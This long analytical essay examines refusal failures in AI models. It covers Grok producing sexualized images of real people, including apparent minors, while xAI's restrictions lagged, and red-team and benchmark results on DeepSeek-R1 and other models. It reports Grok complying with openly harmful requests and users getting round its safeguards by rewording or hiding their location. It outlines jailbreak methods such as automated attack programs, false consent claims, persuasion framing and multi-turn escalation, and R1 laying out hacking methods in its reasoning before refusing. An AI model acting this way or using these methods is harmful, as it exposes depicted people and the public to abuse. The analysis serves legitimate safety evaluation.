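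Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) describes a December 28 image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. xAI made no comment for days, and the "apology" that circulated was text Grok had written at a user's request. By early January, requests for sexualized images averaged nearly 6,700 an hour. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics analyzed over 20,000 of Grok's images and found that more than half showed people in "minimal attire" and 2% appeared to show minors. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

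xAI's written rules prohibited much of this. Its acceptable use policy forbade users to sexualize children or depict real people pornographically. Its basic refusal policy, which applied to Grok itself, covered child sexual exploitation. The images of children therefore broke a stated rule for the model. A picture of an adult in a bikini is a harder case, because it may not count as pornography, and whether making it is a crime depends on the country.

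Grok's instructions seem to have made it less cautious about requests for sexualised images. Virginia sued Musk's companies in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), the state says xAI's published prompts told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. If Virginia quotes them fairly, the prompts allowed Grok to ignore the clearest warning signs in a request. The near-zero compliance rates that xAI had published for Grok 4 did not reveal this problem because they came from text conversations.

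### Restrictions and tests in January 2026

xAI first restricted the tools on January 9. From then on, X users needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images by asking Grok on the network, but the separate Grok app remained free, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations.

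On January 14, X announced that it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. A second measure, quoted in Kapoor (2026), *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, blocked users from generating such images on X "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Under this measure, local law determined what Grok would refuse, so the same request could fail in one country and succeed in another.

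Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the weeks before and after these changes. Between November 2025 and January 22, 2026, its testers used the iPhone app, the website and @grok, with free and paid accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. In the app, some accounts gave a false age. The testers tried text, voice, images, video and the animated "companions", with Kids Mode on and off. They avoided sophisticated jailbreaks that most teenagers could not use.

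Kids Mode did not stop Grok from generating sexualized images. In long conversations, the companion meant for teenagers began using the adult companions' voices and sexual content. The website didn't ask for users' ages. Common Sense Media also found that @grok tolerated more abuse and conspiracy theories than the app, so results from one Grok product may not apply to another.

On January 15, Common Sense Media's testers could still fairly easily get revealing fake images of real people from a free account. They reported that users got past the new safeguards with less obvious wording or by hiding their location. Common Sense Media published no counts, so its assessment shows which failures occurred but not how often. Its figures on the scale of the problem came from news reports.

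Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) comes closer to a refusal test. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. They falsely told it that the people pictured had not consented, and in some requests they added that the person was a victim of abuse.

The fuller text of *Grok still produces sexualized images* in the Irish Examiner reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between January 14 and 16 and with 29 of 43 (67%) on January 27 and 28. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, so the drop is weak evidence of improvement. Grok called a request inappropriate only seven times. In other cases where it did not comply, it returned an error, gave no answer or showed a different person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined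 every identical or near-identical request.

These were plain requests that openly described the harm, so the vulnerability of all models to attack cannot explain the results. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sexual acts, which Grok might have refused more often. They also found that Grok's public account no longer produced the earlier flood of images. The January restriction had worked much better on that account, which had caused the scandal, than in the private chatbot.

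### Pressure from courts and governments

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com in June. Some may have dated from before the restrictions, so they are better evidence of poor removal than of what Grok would still generate. But instructions for getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly.

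xAI enforced its rules against users as well. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, its first such case according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. The same month, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. Virginia argues that the January announcement misled the public, since people could still make the images in the separate app and on the website. The company, by then called SpaceXSI, replied that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". That is a reasonable answer about jailbreaks but not about the requests Reuters made.

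A European Union ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law. X's three annual risk reports under existing EU rules never mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

### How much a quick correction proves

| Change | Layer | What followed | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: misinformation line removed | System prompt | Grok criticized Musk again by the next day | Users' complaints |
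| May 2025: earlier prompt restored | System prompt for @grok | Off-topic replies stopped within hours | Users' complaints and, xAI said, internal policy |
| July 2025: @grok switched off, extra lines deleted | The product, then its instructions | Posts stopped 16 hours after the faulty update | Public outcry |
| January 9, 2026: payment required on X | Access to the tool | Subscribers and app users could continue | Public and government pressure |
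| January 14, 2026: edits of real people blocked on X | Probably a filter | Public posts improved, but the chatbot still complied | Government pressure, with local law deciding part of the scope |

None of these corrections began with a new published rule about refusals. The political ones were fast partly because xAI only had to delete a few lines or turn off an account. Making a model refuse every kind of serious harm is a larger task, because people can describe a weapon or a fraud in countless ways, and some will keep rewording a request until it works. Users who put similar effort into getting around Grok's political instructions also succeeded. The broader instructions also had side effects, including answers that moved in the wrong direction. So the fact that xAI changed an answer about fertility overnight does not prove that an equally short edit could have made Grok 3 reliably refuse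 to help with crime.

Lack of ability is a much weaker excuse for the images. The user had already stated the purpose, so Grok did not have to detect it, and three rivals declined. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. That may explain why xAI had not built better safeguards beforehand, but not why the tools stayed available once xAI knew about the problem.

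In July 2025, xAI turned off @grok's text replies before it understood the problem. It could have suspended photo editing of people in the same way in January while it worked on a filter. Instead, it first charged for the feature on X and left it free in the app. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called this "a business model that puts profits ahead of kids' safety". xAI's motives are disputed, but the decision supports the priorities view for sexual images, since xAI had promoted a permissive image tool and a suspension would have lost it users. The decision is weaker evidence for that view on nerve agents, where xAI had no comparable product to protect and had added filters within days.

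## What DeepSeek-R1 refused and answered in early 2025

At the end of January 2025, security companies reported that they could get DeepSeek-R1 to help with almost anything harmful, but nearly all of their evidence came from jailbreaks. Researchers who made harmful requests without jailbreaks found that R1 refused many of them, though it answered far more than some American models did.

### Fifty requests from Cisco

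The most widely quoted result appeared on January 31, eleven days after R1's release. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and ran an automated jailbreaking program on them. They set R1's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0, so that repeating a prompt should produce much the same reply. R1 answered all 50 requests, according to software that checked for refusals and people who verified the successful jailbreaks.

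Cisco counted a request as answered if the program found any jailbreak that worked, but did not say how many attempts the program could make. The whole assessment cost less than $50, or at most a dollar per request.

SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists the five models that Cisco compared with R1. The counts below assume that every model received the same 50 requests.

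| Model | Weights | Requests answered | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Open | 48 | 96% | 86–99% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Closed | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | Closed | 32 | 64% | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Closed | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | Closed | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

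A perfect score on 50 requests doesn't prove that the attack always works. If its true success rate is *p* and the requests are independent, the chance of 50 successes in a row is

*p*^50,

which is 2.5% when *p* is about 0.93. The result is therefore compatible with any true rate from about 93% upwards.

The test also doesn't show that R1 was weaker than Llama. Llama refused 2 of its 50 requests and R1 refused none, but two refusals scattered at random over the 100 results would both land on the same model about half the time. The gap between Claude and o1-preview could also easily be chance. But 50 requests are enough to show that R1 did worse than either of those two.

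Some coverage made R1 look like more of an outlier than it was. CSIS wrote that GPT-4o had blocked 86% of the harmful prompts and Gemini 64%, but those were the shares that got through. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* correctly gave 86% as an attack success rate, though it garbled the model's name. CSIS also wrote that DeepSeek was 11 times more likely than other models to be exploited by cybercriminals. That probably distorts a claim by the security company Enkrypt AI that, according to Tech Monitor, R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output. CX Today read Cisco's chart more carefully and noted that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o.

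### Whether the developers' policies predicted the ranking

Written policies would not have predicted the differences Cisco found between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. These companies, three of the four whose policies HarmBench draws on, forbid users to seek roughly the same kinds of help, but their models' attack success rates ranged from 26% to 96%.

OpenAI is the clearest case. The same usage policies covered both GPT-4o and o1-preview, so they can't explain why the program succeeded with 43 requests on one and 13 on the other.

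The ranking also fits poorly with two explanations for R1's result. Cisco suggested that R1's training methods, including those that taught it to reason, might have compromised its safeguards, but o1-preview, also a reasoning model, resisted best. The other explanation was a small budget, which can't account for Llama's 96%, because Meta had plenty of money. Open weights fit the ranking better, since the two open-weight models had the highest rates, although GPT-4o, a closed model, was not far behind.

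Part of o1-preview's lead may have come from a filter in OpenAI's service. A similar filter seems to have protected o3-mini in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, where the service rejected 565 of 1,260 unsafe messages, apparently before the model had processed them.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and each measures it accurately. Nobody would judge a medical treatment by comparing one group's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. Cisco avoided the worst of this problem by using the same benchmark and attack program for every model. But its graders checked for refusals and working jailbreaks, not for breaches of each developer's policy.

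### The Wall Street Journal and Unit 42

Cisco did not report how R1 responded to plain requests, but a Wall Street Journal trial of the DeepSeek app gives some indication. In *DeepSeek Offers Bioweapon, Self-Harm Information*, Schechner (2025) wrote that the apps of major developers, including DeepSeek, refuse direct requests to explain how to make weapons of mass destruction. According to Tech Monitor's summary of the trial, R1 replied that the premise was false and harmful when asked to describe the Holocaust as a hoax, and it sent users who asked about suicide to emergency hotlines.

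Simple jailbreaks got past these refusals. R1 then produced plans for an attack with a biological weapon, a phishing email with malware, an antisemitic manifesto and a social media campaign promoting self-harm to teenagers. ChatGPT refused similar prompts. The reports do not give the number of requests the newspaper made or how many failed, so the trial does not show how often R1 complied. Because the newspaper used the app, some of the refusals may have come from DeepSeek's filter.

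Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its test the day before Cisco did. With three jailbreaking techniques, it obtained instructions for a petrol bomb and help writing software that steals data or records keystrokes. Unit 42 acknowledged that such information is easy to find online. Its senior vice president, Sam Rubin, told the Journal that R1 lacked "minimum guardrails" and that his team had broken it much faster than other models. The Journal's results from plain requests are evidence against his claim about guardrails, at least for the app.

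Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) described Unit 42's target as R1, but the team had tested a distilled model, one of the largest and most popular. Unit 42 wrote that it had "no reason to believe" the web version would respond differently. However, the web version had a filter that the downloaded model lacked, which was a reason to expect different responses.

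### Plain requests in English and Chinese

Academic and industry researchers soon reported rates ranging from 0% to 69% for requests without jailbreaks. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a test with 200 HarmBench requests in six categories. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 prompts compiled from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies.

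Two Chinese teams based their questions on China's official security requirements for generative AI services. For *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), Ying, Zheng and colleagues wrote 3,100 test cases and used them in both Chinese and English. For *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecom company China Unicom tested only in Chinese. They did not state the number of questions, but their percentages imply about 460.

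| Study | Language | Requests | Model | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | English | 200 | R1 | 30.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues | English | 5,694 | R1 | 48.4% |
| Ying and colleagues | English | 3,100 | R1 | 54.3–69.0%, by category |
| Ying and colleagues | Chinese | 3,100 | R1 | 14.8–28.0%, by category |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chinese | About 460 | R1 | 0% |
| *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* | English | 1,260 | Distilled, 70 billion parameters | 12.0% |

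Much of the spread comes from what the researchers asked. One of the AIR-Bench prompts, written in Scots dialect, asks for help getting reworded articles past plagiarism checkers. In the English test by Ying and colleagues, R1 did worst on commercial misconduct, which includes unfair competition. Helping with either doesn't show that a model would help with nerve agents. All 1,260 messages in the last row included a persuasion technique, such as citing an expert, and some also used role-play.

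Grading affects the results at least as much. The two Chinese teams started from the same official document, yet Ying and colleagues judged 27.3% of R1's Chinese replies about discrimination unsafe, while Zhang and colleagues judged none harmful. R1 refused only 32% of the discrimination questions in Zhang and colleagues' test, so the graders must have found its answers to most of them acceptable. That is hard to reconcile with an example in the same paper, in which R1 suggests ways to bring about age discrimination through workplace or social culture. Either the example came from outside the scored set or the graders were lenient.

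*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* is the most useful of these studies for assessing serious harm, because it breaks down the HarmBench results by subject. R1 gave harmful replies to 46.4% of the requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, 42.5% of those about cybercrime and 58.8% of those about misinformation, but only 5.3% of those about harassment. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, attributes the model's poor HarmBench score to questions about intellectual property, but that doesn't account for these results, because none of the six categories in this test concerned copyright.

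People who tested R1 in English met a much less guarded model than most Chinese users did. Ying and colleagues put the same cases to R1 in both languages, and its average rate across the four categories they scored was about 22% in Chinese and 62% in English. They found a much smaller gap for DeepSeek's earlier model V3, at about 9% in Chinese and 13% in English. Part of R1's gap may exist because DeepSeek trained it to satisfy Chinese regulators, who would test it in Chinese. But V3 came from the same company under the same regulators, so something in R1's own training must also have contributed.

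### Whether training for reasoning weakened refusals

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's training methods had damaged R1's safeguards, and the comparison with V3 is consistent with that. In the HarmBench test, judging by the reported percentages, R1 gave harmful replies to 13 of 28 chemical and biological requests, and V3 to 1 of 28. Ying and colleagues also found that R1 did worse than V3 on plain requests in every category and in both languages.

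However, R1 gave safe replies to 51.6% of the AIR-Bench prompts, compared with 38.8% for V3, and it refused more often than V3 in the China Unicom test. The two models also had different safety training, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of learning to reason.

One of the distilled models allows a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek made it by training Meta's Llama 3.3 to imitate R1, so testers can compare the model before and after that training. Zhou and colleagues did this on four benchmarks, and the share of safe replies fell on all of them. In tests where the model could run code, the share fell from 70.4% to 43.2%. Imitating R1 probably weakened refusals that Meta had trained into Llama, though DeepSeek may not have intended this. The result is good evidence about the distilled models, which Unit 42 and *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* tested, but weaker evidence about R1 itself.

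### Harmful reasoning behind a refusal

R1 displays its reasoning before its answer, and Zhou and colleagues graded the safety of each separately. On AIR-Bench, the final answer was safe 51.6% of the time and the reasoning 48.5%. The gap was wider on a set of jailbreak prompts, where the answer was safe 33.2% of the time and the reasoning 18.9%.

In one example, a user asked how to break into the United Nations' computer networks. The distilled or full R1 model worked through several possible methods, noted that breaking in was illegal, and then told the user that it couldn't help. Someone who looked only at the last line would count this as a refusal, but the user could already have read the methods in the reasoning. In milder cases, the reasoning only mentioned general facts while the model looked for a harmless way to respond.

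The researchers also observed that R1's reasoning usually determined whether it refused. R1 declined when it concluded that a request was unsafe, though it sometimes identified the danger and complied anyway, as Grok 4 did in July 2025. Users can see the reasoning of a model like R1, so a rule that it must refuse certain requests is incomplete unless the rule also covers that reasoning.

### Attack success mistaken for willingness

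Press reports often blurred the difference between answering a plain harmful request and answering one disguised by a jailbreak. Capacity Media's headline, *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*, did not mention jailbreaks. Gizmodo wrote that DeepSeek "went along with basically everything the researchers threw at it". Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, mentioned jailbreaks but described the test as 50 common trick questions, whereas Cisco had used 50 harmful requests and a program that searched for ways to disguise them. Cisco added to the confusion by writing that R1 had "failed to block a single harmful prompt".

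Readers objected almost at once in the comments under Cisco's post. Several pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o had done nearly as badly. One called the test a benchmark of self-censorship and argued that an open model's limits belong in its license, where everyone can read them, rather than in the model. R1 is a poor example for the license argument because its MIT License doesn't limit what people may use it for.

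The objection about willingness is sound, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* contains the best evidence for it. The researchers had R1 write jailbreaks for the 200 HarmBench requests, then tried them on four models. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies.

| Model | Plain requests | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5 | 76.0 |
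| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5 | 73.0 |

R1 answered 60 plain requests in 200, while Gemma, a small open-weight model from Google, answered one. Under attack, the two were indistinguishable. The right-hand column alone would therefore suggest that they were equally safe, although R1 was far more likely to answer an ordinary user who openly asked for help with a crime.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts this in general terms. The value of a test result depends on how much likelier it is from an unsafe model than from a safe one. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on safe ones. One success multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by

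0.9 / 0.1 = 9,

and one failure divides them by the same number. If the attack succeeds 90% of the time on both kinds, neither result changes the odds at all. For R1 and Gemma, the corresponding ratio is about 1 under attack and 60 for plain requests, though the 60 is imprecise because it depends on Gemma's single harmful reply.

Gemma's result also shows that a developer can train an open-weight model far smaller than R1 to refuse plain requests, which weakens open release and limited size as excuses for R1. The claim that most models fail such tests fits the right-hand column of the table but not the left.

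DeepSeek's defenders still have to explain why ease of attack isn't itself a weakness. DJ Sampath of Cisco told Wired, as Futurism reported, that jailbreaks become "a big deal" when companies build models into important systems, where a bad output can have further consequences. Someone who intends harm will also try again after a refusal, which is little obstacle if a dollar's worth of automated attempts is enough to get past it. Axios reported that American models were vulnerable too, but that researchers were finding them harder to trick than before.

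I would accept the reply if the tests had measured how easily each model complied. Cisco recorded only whether the program eventually succeeded, so a model that complied on the first attempt and one that complied on the fiftieth would both have scored 100%. Rubin's remark about speed is relevant evidence, but the reports of it include no times. Cisco did establish that o1-preview and Claude resisted the program on most requests, while R1 resisted it on none.

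R1's score also depended heavily on the attack. The program Cisco used reached 100%, and the jailbreaks R1 wrote for itself reached 72.5%. Zhou and colleagues measured 73.9% with 810 existing jailbreak prompts, the lowest rate of the four open models they tested but well above o3-mini's 56.6%. Their project received funding from Cisco, which makes the comparatively favorable result for R1 more credible. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives only 39.6% for an updated version, R1-0528, on 96 jailbreak prompts. The same version complied with 30.0% of 120 plain requests.

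A high attack success rate can hide progress in refusing plain requests. In 2026, Pelrine found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain request in a set about weapons, terrorism and cyberattacks. Attacks still succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, about as often as in Cisco's earlier test of a DeepSeek model.

### Single messages and longer conversations

Cisco's later research gives another reason not to rank models by one kind of attack. For *Proprietary Problems*, a report from May, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models. They sent each model 2,006 single adversarial messages. They also made 6,986 attacks in conversations, where the attacker could respond to a refusal by rewording the request, splitting it into parts or escalating gradually. The table gives attack success rates in percent for six of the models.

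| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15 | 88.30 |

Single-message attacks succeeded almost equally often against Nova 2 Lite and the version of Grok without reasoning. In conversations, Nova had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also had nearly the same rate on single messages, but in conversations attackers succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude.

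The differences between the extremes are far too large to be chance. The conversation results are less precise than the number of attacks suggests, because Conley and Chang made those attacks in 1,456 conversations, fewer than 100 per model on average, and attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent. They also deliberately chose difficult prompts and tested the models without the system prompts and filters of finished products, so the rates don't describe how the models behave in an app.

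Turning on Grok's reasoning roughly halved its failure rate in conversations. xAI's rules were the same for both settings, so here too no one could have predicted the result from the published policy. Some of Grok's failures may not have broken those rules, because the single-message test included profanity, which xAI had never promised Grok would refuse.

Conley and Chang tested only closed models, so they included no DeepSeek model. Cisco's 2025 ranking came from a program that looked for one successful jailbreak per request. R1, Llama and GPT-4o might have ranked differently in a test of long conversations.

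## Which DeepSeek rules covered the model and which the hosted service

Most of DeepSeek's written rules about harmful content applied to people using its website, app or programming interface (API). Its safety standards covered the model's replies, but only in the hosted service. DeepSeek published no rule on what a downloaded copy of R1 should refuse, so a harmful answer that broke several rules in the app could break none if it came from a copy running on a user's own computer.

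### Terms for users and developers

The terms of use that DeepSeek (2026) published in March 2026 forbid users from generating content that "facilitates, promotes, incites or glorifies violence" or gives instructions for a crime. They also forbid use for "dangerous purposes" that could seriously harm people's health, society or the economy. The bans extend far beyond serious crime, to vulgar language, sexual chatbots and unlabeled impersonations of celebrities. This version was published more than a year after R1, so the terms may have been worded differently when R1 launched.

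Every ban describes something the user must not do. One clause gives DeepSeek "the right" to review users' behavior with risk filters and databases of illegal content, but it doesn't commit the company to doing so.

The terms also forbid attacking DeepSeek's models and searching for vulnerabilities without authorization. An outside researcher's jailbreak test could therefore violate the terms, as it could violate xAI's ban on getting around Grok's safeguards.

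Developers who build products on the API accept a second document, which DeepSeek (2025) last updated on January 20, the day it released R1. It describes the API as "neutral, basic model technology services" that form only part of a finished product and cannot determine how people use it. The developer is therefore responsible for the product, its end users' behavior and everything the model writes, and must set up monitoring and emergency measures against misuse.

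Dividing the work this way makes sense because a company that builds a chemistry tutor knows more about its students than DeepSeek does, and it may need different limits from one that builds a shopping assistant. But "neutral" is an odd description of R1, because DeepSeek trained it on answers labeled safe or unsafe, and whoever chose those labels decided some of what it would refuse.

DeepSeek has also published a description of how it trains its models. In a passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company says it filters hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement out of its training data. This is closer to a rule about the model itself, but it covers only the training data and does not commit DeepSeek to making the model refuse any requests. The list also does not include information about weapons or hacking.

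### How the license changed between V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 under a model license that banned military use, illegal use, harm to minors and false information meant to hurt others, among other things. Anyone who shared the model had to pass on these restrictions. Unlike the terms of use, the license applied to downloaded copies. Like those terms, it set rules only for people's conduct.

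R1 followed less than a month later under the MIT License, which contains no such list, and DeepSeek moved V3 to the same license with an update in March 2025. Two of R1's six smaller, distilled versions came with more restrictions than the full R1 because DeepSeek built them on Meta's Llama models, whose license includes an acceptable use policy that forbids developing weapons.

V3 gave fewer harmful replies than R1 in several tests. V3 also had a stricter license, but a license doesn't affect a model's weights, so the difference must come from training.

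Suppose someone asks R1 how to build a bomb and gets an answer. If this happens in DeepSeek's app, the user has broken the terms of use, and the reply has broken the safety standards that DeepSeek's filter applies. If the user asks through another company's product built on the API, that company is also responsible under the platform terms. If the user runs the full R1 on a private computer, neither the question nor the answer breaks any DeepSeek rule.

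### What Chinese law required

Chinese law also regulated the service more than the model. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. The measures cover DeepSeek's app but not an American researcher who runs a downloaded copy of the model in the United States.

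The Measures prohibit content that promotes subversion or separatism, as well as terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography. Other provisions cover discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and harm to people's health. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it and correct the cause, for example by further training. The duty to correct the cause comes close to requiring the model itself to refuse to produce such content.

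DeepSeek passed some of these duties on to its users almost word for word. Its terms repeat the Measures' ban on using "algorithms, data, platforms" for monopolistic or unfair competition, though someone chatting with an app is unlikely to do this.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee turned the duties into tests. Its technical document, the forerunner of the draft standard that Bit Wise describes, lists 31 risks in five groups and sets three pass rates:

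- at least 90% of sampled replies to questions covering all 31 risks must be acceptable

- the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a sample limited to political content and discrimination

- it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer.

The political group also includes the promotion of terrorism and violence. But explaining how to make a weapon isn't the same as promoting violence, and none of the 31 risks deals specifically with instructions for weapons or hacking. The first test might catch some answers that give such instructions, since it covers harm to other people's health. The finished national standard took effect in November 2025, ten months after R1's release.

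R1's result on the first test would have depended on who graded it. Ying and colleagues judged about 22% of its Chinese replies harmful, more than twice the 10% that a 90% pass rate allows, while Zhang and colleagues judged none harmful.

DeepSeek's voluntary industry pledge of December 2024 covered the company's conduct but did not specify which requests a model should refuse. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments that xAI had accepted.

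### DeepSeek's test of R1 with and without its filter

DeepSeek's closest equivalent to a refusal policy was the set of 11 safety standards in its risk control system. The sixth prohibits advice on making weapons, drugs and "controlled biochemicals", on hacking and online fraud, and on violent crime or terrorism. It is stricter than xAI's basic refusal policy in that it makes no exception for harmless purposes. A dangerous answer still violates the standards if it includes a disclaimer. The first standard explicitly covers replies that a user obtained through role-play or another jailbreak.

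DeepSeek published these standards only in September 2025, when R1's technical paper appeared in *Nature* with a new safety section. The people who tested R1 in January and February could not have compared its replies with the standards.

For that section, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions. It combined questions from this set with jailbreaks chosen at random from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o graded the replies, and DeepSeek found that GPT-4o agreed with human graders on more than 95% of a sample. The table gives R1's results from *DeepSeek-R1* in percent.

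| Questions | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, with filter | Rejected, no filter | Rejected, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 19.7 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 17.2 |
| Illegal and criminal behavior | 28.9 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 39.1 |
| Harm to people, privacy or business | 32.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 29.0 |
| Moral and ethical issues | 16.9 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| All plain questions | 25.2 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 27.3 |
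| Questions with a jailbreak | 85.9 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 87.3 |

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe replies to a quarter of the plain questions and most of the jailbreaks. The filter removed about two-thirds of the unsafe replies to plain questions and 95% of those to jailbreaks. One likely reason for the difference is that a keyword list triggers the filter's review. A harmful question with a long jailbreak added has more words that could match the list, whereas a short plain question may have none.

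The filter also blocked some safe replies. For plain questions, the share of replies that were neither unsafe nor rejected fell from 69.2% without the filter to 64.2% with it. So of the 21.7-percentage-point rise in rejections, about 17 points replaced unsafe replies and 5 replaced safe ones.

DeepSeek's claim that R1 handled questions about crime "exceptionally well" is true only of the hosted service. With the service's filter on, R1's unsafe rate on these questions was 6.6%, lower than those of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba models in the comparison. Without the filter, it was 28.9%, the highest of all the models. The filtered rate gives the fairer comparison between services, because the figures for closed rivals include the effect of any filters their developers use. But it doesn't apply to the R1 model that people downloaded.

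R1 was also far more vulnerable than V3 in this test. Jailbreaks more than tripled R1's rate of unsafe responses and roughly doubled V3's. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* had found much closer rates for the two models under attack, but it used different jailbreaks.

On HarmBench, where a higher score means a safer model, R1 without the filter scored 35.0 when DeepSeek counted the reasoning and 58.0 when it counted only the final answer. With the filter, the scores were 89.3 and 96.3. Hiding the reasoning would therefore have improved R1's safety score considerably, but anyone who runs the weights can always read the reasoning.

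DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages and reported that the filter raised R1's safety score from 74.2% to 85.9%, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 88.3%. A safe reply earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe reply none, so a program that rejected every question would have scored 80%, more than R1 without its filter. Because a service can raise its score by rejecting more questions, the score is a poor measure of how often users receive something dangerous.

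In DeepSeek's test, 91.5% of R1's replies were not unsafe with the filter and 74.8% without it, so R1 would have met the Chinese 90% requirement only with the filter. This was not the official test, and half the questions were in English, but the results suggest that DeepSeek may have needed the filter to satisfy the regulator. If so, it would have had less reason to train the same refusals into the weights.

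These results also don't show that DeepSeek knew about the weakness before it released R1, because the comparison includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after R1, and scores that DeepSeek copied from a public leaderboard in April 2025. The company may have run earlier, unpublished tests. If so, it released the weights knowing that they depended on a filter that people who downloaded them wouldn't get. Otherwise, the enforcement view is right that DeepSeek had rules but hadn't checked whether the model followed them.

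### CAISI's test of the weights

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, published its results on September 30, 2025. It compared DeepSeek's R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. CAISI called R1-0528 DeepSeek's "most secure model", so the other two presumably did no better.

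According to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of calling their developers' APIs. That can be true only of the open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. CAISI therefore compared DeepSeek's models without their risk control system with closed models that may have had filters. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, the risk control system made a difference of more than 80 percentage points, almost as much as the gap CAISI found. It is unclear how much of CAISI's gap came from filters, especially since gpt-oss, which CAISI also tested, is an open model.

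No DeepSeek rule covered CAISI's 94% result, because CAISI ran downloaded copies of the weights. The result shows how they behave, which is important for anyone thinking of using them, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek broke a commitment.

CAISI's announcement included no rate for plain requests. R1-0528 had complied with fewer than a third of plain requests in the *FlagEval Findings Report*, so CAISI's 94% should not be read as a measure of how readily the model helps people who simply ask.

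### Agents that follow the wrong instructions

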